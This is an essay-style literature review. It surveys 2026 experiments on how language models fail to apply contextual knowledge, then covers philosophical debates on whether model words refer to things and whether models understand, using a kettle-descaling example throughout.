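Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Contextual Inference Fails* with instructions for building block structures, a task similar to SHRDLU's. Some instructions omit a colour or a number, which the builder has to guess from context. After an order for three red blocks, for instance, "stack two blocks" most naturally means two more red ones. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out information only when the natural guess is correct. With the other, Literal Lisa, that guess is correct for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions. The builder sees the intended structure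 after each attempt and can learn how the two speakers differ.

The researchers asked three models to rate their confidence from 1 to 4. GPT-5.1's ratings for incomplete instructions were 0.6 points lower when Lisa gave them than when Pia did. The difference was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models gave high ratings to complete instructions from both speakers, so GPT-5.1 and Gemini were not treating Lisa as unreliable in general.

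In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. Asking first therefore earns a net 5 points with either Pia or Lisa. The natural guess earns 10 points with Pia, but guessing loses 3.3 on average with Lisa, so the best strategy is to learn to guess with Pia and ask Lisa.

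None of the models did this. They asked the following number of questions on average:

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1's ratings distinguished most clearly between the speakers, but it almost never asked questions. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction, whoever gave it. People who did the first task sometimes typed questions too, although nobody answered them. Those who asked at least once did so in 37.1 percent of trials with Lisa and 27.5 percent of trials with Pia. A house-sitter who has known the owner for years has the same advantage as a builder who has worked with Pia. An assistant could learn the owner's habits from earlier conversations, but on this evidence it might not use that knowledge to decide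 when to ask.

### The user's country

Sometimes the missing information is about the user. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations with clues that the user is from one of ten countries. A user might mention buying a thermometer at Fnac.com or give a phone number in the French format. The user then asks a question about a picture, such as what the temperature is. The answer should be in Celsius for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American. Other questions call for the local currency or the usual units of distance, speed or room size.

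When asked directly where the user came from, the best model in each of four families was right about 80 percent of the time after one clue and almost always after two. The same models chose the user's units much less often, even though the prompt told them to tailor their answers to the user. When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger ones closed most or all of this gap, but smaller Qwen and Gemma models still fell well short.

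The models' assumptions about country and units were also inconsistent. Without any clues, many declined to name a country, and those that named one most often chose the United States. Yet the models mostly answered in metric units. The researchers conclude that the models hold the relevant facts separately and don't combine them unless the prompt makes them.

### Reading too much into a question

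People often ask a question to say something else. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tests whether models can identify the intended message from the situation. In one example, a timid house guest asks a host sitting by an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The model chooses among five interpretations, and the correct one is a request to close the window. The other four would suit the same question in a different situation, so a model can't find the answer from the question alone.

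On 400 difficult examples, people averaged 88 percent and the best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67 percent, according to the paper's results table. The introduction instead lists GPT-4o as the best model, with 76 percent. People did clearly better by either figure, but the test probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose many of these examples because people had disagreed with the model that generated them. Most models scored about the same when they wrote an explanation before answering.

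Many errors came from reading too much into a situation. In one example, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries whether they need help. People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." The model inferred an unstated meaning that the situation didn't support, much as models in CORE-100 applied a constraint that wasn't there.

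### A familiar game with its rules reversed

The wording of a task can also lead a model to assume background that doesn't apply. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, gave two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, the prisoner's dilemma, a well-known game where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player serves one year in prison if both cooperate and three if both defect. A player who defects alone goes free while the other serves five years. In a reversed version, Ong swapped the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the rules. A model that opens the normal game with "cooperate" should therefore open the reversed one with "defect".

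The table shows how often GPT-4o's first-round choice was "defect", or the neutral label that replaced it, when it reasoned before answering. Each figure comes from 20 runs.

| Wording of the task | Normal rules | Reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% |
| Omits the name but keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 0% | 35% |
| Calls the options X and Y | 5% | 100% |

When the prompt named the game, GPT-4o recalled a famous strategy that begins by cooperating and overlooked the rules it was given. Without the name, it still recognised the game from the two words. Reasoning made this worse, since GPT-4o chose "defect" in 70 percent of runs of the reversed game when it answered without reasoning first. It followed the new rules consistently only with the neutral labels. These labels may not suit newer models, and they wouldn't help much with everyday requests, because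 replacing "water" and "plants" with X and Y would remove the knowledge the assistant needs.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may not know that the car has to be there, or may know and fail to use that knowledge. The mistakes give some evidence that the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car through an automatic wash, and then chose "walk". In Jo's first study, Claude almost always corrected itself when asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. That question points to the problem, though, so the corrections show that Claude could recognise the constraint, but not that it could have found it unaided.

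Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, make the most explicit case that models fail to use knowledge they have. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers to make each one look like a calculation problem. In July 2026, the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to calculate in 54.8 percent of cases. GLM-5.1 complied without objecting in 28.6 percent of cases, and in another 44.0 percent it noticed the problem but complied anyway.

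When the researchers removed the original task and asked about the problem directly, the models usually had the relevant knowledge. But this follow-up examined cases where a model had already mentioned the problem, so it provides little evidence about cases where the model raised no objection. The researchers also kept requests that a model had failed during development, so the scores don't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

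CORE-100 provides a better argument. Most of the models changed their answer in most of the pairs when a word or two changed, which would be hard to do without knowing something about couches and lamps. Missing knowledge also doesn't explain why they so often applied constraints that weren't there. They may have learned to prefer the cautious option, or to expect a trick in questions like these, especially if they had trained on discussions of the car wash. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such training could have raised the models' scores where a constraint applied.

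Unused knowledge, then, better explains most of these failures in the larger models. The models that had a map of the fruits but didn't use it failed in a similar way. Smaller models may also lack some of the knowledge or the ability to combine it, since instructions to reason about the user's country didn't close the gap for them. But these studies examined only what models write or the probability they assign to each answer. Li and colleagues suggest applying probes and patching to their pairs. If pasting activations from "couch" into the question about the lamp changed the answer, researchers could trace where the object's weight affects the decision and where a short distance overrides it.

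## 2023–2026: what philosophers conclude about reference and understanding

Suppose the owner of the plants adds a second line to the note: "Descale the kettle." The house-sitter comes from an area with soft water and has never seen limescale, the chalky crust that hard water leaves in a kettle, so they type the instruction into an assistant. The assistant recommends filling the kettle with equal parts water and white vinegar, boiling it, letting it stand for an hour, then emptying and rinsing it. The advice works. Philosophers still disagree about whether "kettle" in this answer refers to kettles or only gains meaning when the house-sitter reads it, and about whether the assistant understood the instruction.

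Knowing whether a language model's words refer to things in the world doesn't settle whether the model understands them, or vice versa. Nerve cells in the visual cortex, for example, represent the edges of objects without understanding edges. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a language model's words can be about things in the world, but they don't claim that any model understands what it writes.

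### Five kinds of grounding

Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could have meanings of their own. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same about the vectors a language model computes with. The vectors are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols, because training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. But the vector for "kettle" could be close to the one for "teapot" without either referring to a real object. The assistant's answer can't simply inherit its meaning from an author, as a photocopy does, because nobody may have written those sentences before.

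Researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different relations:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "kettle" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Kettles themselves |
| Sensorimotor | Memories of how a kettle looks, feels and sounds |
| Relational | Other words, such as "boil" and "spout" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by it |
| Epistemic | Stored facts, for example in a product database |

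Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. Other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which then needs its own connection to the world. A mental picture of a kettle, for instance, still has to be connected to what it depicts. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist only in the conclusions they allow people to draw. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

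### What it takes to be about limescale

Their account of reference comes from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain representation by biological function. An internal state represents something, on these theories, only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system uses the information. The state must also have the function of carrying that information. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped past animals survive, which explains why there are still hearts. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of toads, whose visual systems have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with such states caught more flies, so the states now have the function of representing these objects.

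Functions make mistakes possible. When an optical illusion causes the brain's edge detectors to respond where there is no edge, the response is an error only because the detectors' function is to detect edges. Smoke does not have the function of indicating fire, so smoke without fire is not an error.

A language model learns about kettles second-hand, from text shaped by its writers' experience of boiling water and scrubbing off limescale. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think learning indirectly prevents the model's words from referring to real things. Most people can likewise talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they learned about it from others.

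It is harder to show that anything in the model has the function of carrying this information. Pretraining rewards correct predictions of the next token, so it measures success only against text. Preference training can also reward accuracy. If people compare two answers about descaling and choose the more accurate one, training strengthens the internal states that make accurate answers more likely. If a state helps because it carries information about what dissolves limescale, carrying that information becomes its function. A false answer is then a malfunction, so a model that sometimes makes things up can still meet the condition.

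Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about pretraining alone. Thousands of differently worded tips about limescale depend on the same few facts, so a network may predict the tips more efficiently by tracking those facts than by memorising the wording. Their main example is Othello-GPT, and they expect the argument to work only in limited areas. Household advice on the web is much messier than Othello, which has strict rules and a definite board position after every move.

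### Objections to the argument from training

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure like preference training could give a model's words their meaning, when most of the model's abilities come from pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and meaning are separate, since simple animals have meaningful internal states and a complicated machine could write impressive text without having any. Their reply is consistent, but it has the awkward implication that if a base model and a preference-trained assistant gave a house-sitter identical advice about a kettle, only the assistant's words might be about kettles.

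Others doubt that preference training connects a model to the world at all. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, argues that pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects their representations towards human beliefs. If the people judging the answers wrongly believed that salt dissolves limescale, training would favour answers that recommend salt.

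Pupils also get better marks for agreeing with their teacher, but an essay about limescale isn't about the teacher's beliefs. Unlike a language model, though, a pupil can look inside a kettle. Some training does go beyond human opinion, as when a program runs the model's code to see whether it works. The objection that models learn only what human judges approve of is therefore weaker for code than for advice about limescale, which the judges may never test.

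The two conditions may also be too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 blog post revisiting their argument, a reader said that the internal states of a simple electronic controller also exist to guide successful behaviour. Even the switch that turns off an electric kettle when the water boils might meet the conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they don't equate representation with understanding. But then an assistant's words could refer to kettles even if the assistant had no more understanding than the switch.

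### Words that refer through other people

Philosophers of language have an account of reference that doesn't rely on biology. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell the difference. Saul Kripke argued that names pass from speaker to speaker and keep their reference, even if later speakers know almost nothing about the person named. On this view, called externalism, reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

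Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). If ants happened to trace the word "kettle" in the sand, it would refer to nothing, but the same word in a model's training text has a history that leads back to people talking about kettles. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history may be enough for the model's own words to refer. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already argued in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that externalist theories can apply to AI systems once philosophers remove the parts of those theories that are specific to humans.

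Externalism can also explain how the assistant could refer to this kettle, which no training text mentions. A telephone helpline adviser can talk about a caller's kettle without seeing it, because the caller has already referred to it. In the same way, when the assistant says to rinse "it", the word could refer to the owner's kettle through the house-sitter's message.

But Kripke held that a name keeps its reference only if the new speaker intends to use it for the same person or thing. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is using it to refer to the aardvark. Whether a language model has intentions is as controversial as whether it understands. A function acquired in training might take the place of the intention, which would combine externalism with the biological account. Even then, reference would be weak evidence of understanding, since Putnam's "elm" referred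 to elms although he knew very little about them.

### A thousand words learned by experience

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad argues that some words need to be grounded directly. A child learns what a kettle is by trial and error, finding out which features matter for handling it correctly. Other words can then be grounded indirectly through definitions. A house-sitter can learn "limescale" from a description because they already know "hard", "white" and "crust" from experience. Research on how dictionary entries depend on one another suggests that as few as 1,000 directly grounded words could be enough to define the rest.

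A language model hasn't connected any of these 1,000 words with experience, so Harnad thinks it can't ground other words through definitions either. He calls its performance "cheating" because it uses nearly everything people have written as crib notes. In his account, people can talk about uranium without having seen it because they can learn about it through words they connect with their own experience. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad explains what blind people know about colour in the same way.

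Harnad accepts that people can learn from a source that lacks grounding. The house-sitter can learn what limescale is from a dictionary, even though the dictionary understands nothing. On his view, the assistant's advice is useful and means something to the house-sitter but not to the assistant.

Harnad's remedy requires the ability to recognise and handle things themselves, so Coelho Mollo and Millière are not quite fair when they object that it connects words only to sensory representations. Their stronger argument is that how a representation came to be about something is separate from whether it is about it. People needed direct experience to learn their first words, but a different kind of learner might not. In their 2026 post, they acknowledge that models' complete dependence on other people's experience makes them substantially different from living things. The disagreement is hard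 to settle with examples, because there is no uncontroversial case of a speaker who managed without any direct experience.

### Grounding that people have already done

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They compare a person who consults reliable sources with one who asks a model. Let $h$ be the person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of statements an ideally well-informed person could draw from the sources, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set of statements a reader takes from the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if

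$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

so everything the reader takes from the output must also be in the human set. Any other statement counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true.

The framework also shows why short instructions are difficult. Someone with an electric kettle and someone with a stovetop kettle could both type "descale the kettle", but only the stovetop kettle can safely go into a sink full of water. If $p(h)$ is the prompt a person types in situation $h$, an answer that suits everyone who types it can contain only statements from

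$$\bigcap_{h' : p(h') = p(h)} P_{\text{human}}(h')$$

This is the set of statements that reliable sources support in every situation that leads to the same prompt. The house-sitter can see which kettle it is, so they can use more of the available knowledge than an assistant that has only the prompt.

In this framework, people connect directly to the world through experience, whereas models only exploit content that people have already grounded. This convincingly explains where a model's information comes from, and Coelho Mollo and Millière largely agree. It doesn't prove that the output has no meaning of its own, because the framework assumes from the start that the user interprets it. Borrowed words can also acquire real meaning for the borrower. When the house-sitter learns "limescale" from the assistant, even Harnad would count the word as grounded, though only because the house-sitter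 already knows other words from experience.

### Shared practice

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that the meaning of many words lies in how people use them. This offers a way to think about meaning without first finding a link between words and things. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he describes a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who brings one. The assistant understands the word by taking part in this practice. Similarly, when someone is asked to descale a kettle, only the usual practice rules out chipping off the crust with a screwdriver, as with Searle's "cut".

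This can count against language models, since they have learned from text about such practices without bringing anyone a slab. Reto Gubelmann reaches the opposite conclusion in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024). He argues that the grounding problem arises from a theory of mind in which thinking means computing with symbols in an inner language, and those symbols need a source of meaning. Words in natural languages already have meaning through the norms that govern their use. Gubelmann sees no good reason to treat a language model's inner workings as an inner language, so he concludes that the grounding problem doesn't arise for these models.

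This is a good reply to the demand that every vector have its own link to an object, but it leaves open whether a model follows the norms or only produces text that conforms to them. The evidence so far is mixed. Models can learn an invented verb like "aphon" from its use in a game, but some trained models respond the same way to an instruction and its negation.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also explains meaning through practice, specifically drawing conclusions from what people say. It treats truth and reference as part of this practice rather than as relations to objects outside language. The paper acknowledges that, on this view, models can access truths about the world only through the people who provide text and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

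Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that readers begin with inherited assumptions and come to understand a text by letting it challenge them. He said they must also apply the text to their own circumstances, as a judge applies a law to a case. For the house-sitter, this means working out what "descale the kettle" requires in this kitchen, perhaps in time for the owner to have tea after the journey.

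A language model inherits many assumptions and can revise them during a conversation, but it doesn't always do so, as when Gemini disputed the date. These revisions don't normally change the model's weights, so the next conversation may start from the old assumptions. People can also forget what they learn in a conversation, so it's hard to say whether models differ from people here in kind or only in degree.

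### Something at stake

In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) also returns to Haugeland's complaint that computers don't care about anything. He argues that only someone who cares and can take responsibility can understand. He opposes "additive" theories, which treat understanding as built by adding one capacity to another. On a "transformative" view, caring changes what it means to use language, so engineers couldn't simply add it to a finished language system.

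Suppose the assistant advised mixing bleach with the vinegar, which releases poisonous chlorine gas. A person who gave this advice would have to live with the consequences. The assistant could produce an apology, but it would be no worse off.

A critic might point to a bored cleaner who doesn't care about the kettle but understands how to descale it. Lemelin could reply that the cleaner cares about other things, such as keeping the job and avoiding poisonous gas. This protects his view from the example but makes it hard to test, because every person who understands language cares about something. His argument does more to explain why people can't hold an assistant responsible for its advice than to prove that the assistant doesn't understand how vinegar works.

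### Understanding in degrees

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected. They look inside networks for mechanisms that make such connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. A model would understand limescale in this sense if one internal feature responded to "limescale", "the white crust in my kettle" and a photograph of the crust, and responded strongly to little else. The feature would also have to help produce the model's answers about limescale.

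State-of-the-world understanding connects such features into facts, for example that vinegar dissolves limescale. It also includes tracking changes, such as that the kettle now contains vinegar.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with the principle that explains them. Limescale consists mainly of calcium carbonate, which reacts with the acetic acid in vinegar:

$$\mathrm{CaCO_3} + 2\,\mathrm{CH_3COOH} \rightarrow \mathrm{Ca(CH_3COO)_2} + \mathrm{H_2O} + \mathrm{CO_2}$$

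Someone who grasps this can work out that lemon juice should also remove limescale, that the bubbles are carbon dioxide, and that vinegar can damage a marble worktop, because marble is also mostly calcium carbonate.

One piece of evidence that networks can discover such principles is a phenomenon called grokking. For a long time, a network seems only to memorise its training examples. Then it suddenly becomes good at new ones, usually while its internal complexity falls, as if a compact method had replaced the memorised examples. The early experiments used small networks and simple mathematical tasks, so they don't show that an assistant has found the principle behind descaling.

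According to Beckmann and Queloz, the same model may use a principle for one question and a crude shortcut for another, so they don't assign the whole model to one level. Researchers therefore have to find out which mechanism produced a given answer. For example, the assistant could represent the chemistry and recommend lemon juice for that reason, or it could recommend lemon juice because many websites do.

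They also consider the objection that information can be present in a system without the system representing it. An expert can find jet streams in the output of a climate model, but nobody would say that the model understands them. They respond that Othello-GPT stores its board in a simple format and uses it to choose moves, as the editing experiments showed. This is a good answer for Othello-GPT, but researchers would need similar evidence for limescale.

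### Tracking every domino

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that keeping track of objects and their changing states is not enough for human-level understanding. They use Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a domino computer that tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641 by lining up 641 dominoes and starts the machine, and a certain domino elsewhere never falls. An observer who tracks every domino can explain this by saying that none of its neighbours fell either. But the real explanation is that 641 is prime, which a list of standing dominoes doesn't include.

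Mathematicians make a similar distinction between checking a proof and understanding it. A reader can confirm that every step is valid without seeing why the steps come in that order or which one contains the main idea. Gupta and Pruthi also discuss Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. To understand the theory, a student has to know that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Likewise, a system could track the crust, the vinegar and the bubbles without representing why anyone would descale a kettle.

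Gupta and Pruthi reject the inference that a model understands because it has a world model, but they don't claim that AI models can't understand. Their objection therefore applies to state-of-the-world understanding on its own, and applies much less to principled understanding, which requires more than tracking states. A defender of world models could add "641 is prime" to the states that a world model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi respond that this would make the idea of a world model less informative and harder to refute.

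### Photographs, tools and robots

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) maintains that meaning requires grounding but that a model can achieve grounding without images or a body. Images aren't sufficient either. The model CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with captions. Its training connects the word "kettle" to pictures of kettles but measures success only by the matches, so it's doubtful that CLIP's internal states have the function of representing kettles themselves.

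Attaching a language model to a robot also doesn't by itself change how the model's words are grounded. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and other software controls the robot's movements. Its developers didn't train the language model further on whether the robot succeeded. If such a robot knocked over a kettle, this would have no effect on the language model's internal states.

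Newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, differ because training links what they perceive to what they do. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such training preserves some internal states because they help the robot achieve a result in the world. If a robot learned to descale kettles this way, its training would depend on what happens to the limescale as well as on what people believe about it. That would answer the objection about human beliefs much better than preference training alone does.

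The main accounts of reference give different answers to whether the word "kettle" refers to kettles in these systems:

| | Text-only base model | Assistant trained on preferences | Same assistant with a photo | Robot trained on successful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Perhaps, in limited areas | Yes, if training rewarded accuracy | The photo alone changes nothing | Yes, with an additional source of grounding |
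| Mandelkern and Linzen | Possibly, through the history of its words | Possibly, for the same reason | Possibly, for the same reason | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Harnad | No | No | No | Only if it could recognise and handle things much as people do |

Tools also raise the question of which part of a system has meaning. An assistant connected to the kettle's temperature sensor would receive information about this particular kettle without a person describing it. But the language model might have learned what such readings mean only from text, while other software stores them and controls when the next one is taken. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components could acquire meaning in different ways, so philosophers may need separate accounts of meaning for the model, its memory and the whole system.

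### What experiments could settle

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts about the assistant. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained assistant. Both would give the house-sitter the same advice, yet on their account the untrained network's words refer to nothing because it has no history of learning, though even a little training would begin to give it one. Every probe and patching experiment would have the same result in both networks, so these experiments can't settle whether "refer" should mean something that depends on history.

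Much of the dispute about whether language models understand is about how to use the word. Both sides agree that a text-only assistant has never lifted a kettle and has nothing to lose if one is ruined. Harnad and Lemelin think this rules out understanding, while Beckmann and Queloz apply the word to ways of connecting information that don't require a body or a stake in the outcome. The choice of definition has practical consequences, because people tend to trust someone who understands a task and to hold that person responsible for mistakes.

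Other disagreements are factual. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a structural match between a model's internal states and the world makes those states represent the world only if the match helps explain the model's success at a task. The paper suggests that text-based models could plausibly meet this condition. Researchers could look for evidence by changing the relevant activations and observing the answers.

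They could also find out whether a model's concepts match ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière suspect that some may be "alien", because the model learned them under such different conditions. For example, a single internal state might cover limescale, rust and every other deposit that acid removes. That state would be about real things but wouldn't match the house-sitter's concept of limescale.

Researchers could test whether preference training makes a model's internal states track facts or human beliefs by using questions that the human judges often get wrong but for which the training text contains good evidence of the right answer. If preference training moved the internal states towards the judges' mistakes, that would support the view that it makes those states track beliefs.

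The chemistry of descaling would make a good test of principled understanding. Researchers could describe two invented stones to the assistant, one that fizzes under lemon juice and one that doesn't, and ask whether vinegar is safe on a worktop made of each. An assistant that applies the chemistry should warn against vinegar on the stone that fizzes, even though it can't have read about either stone.
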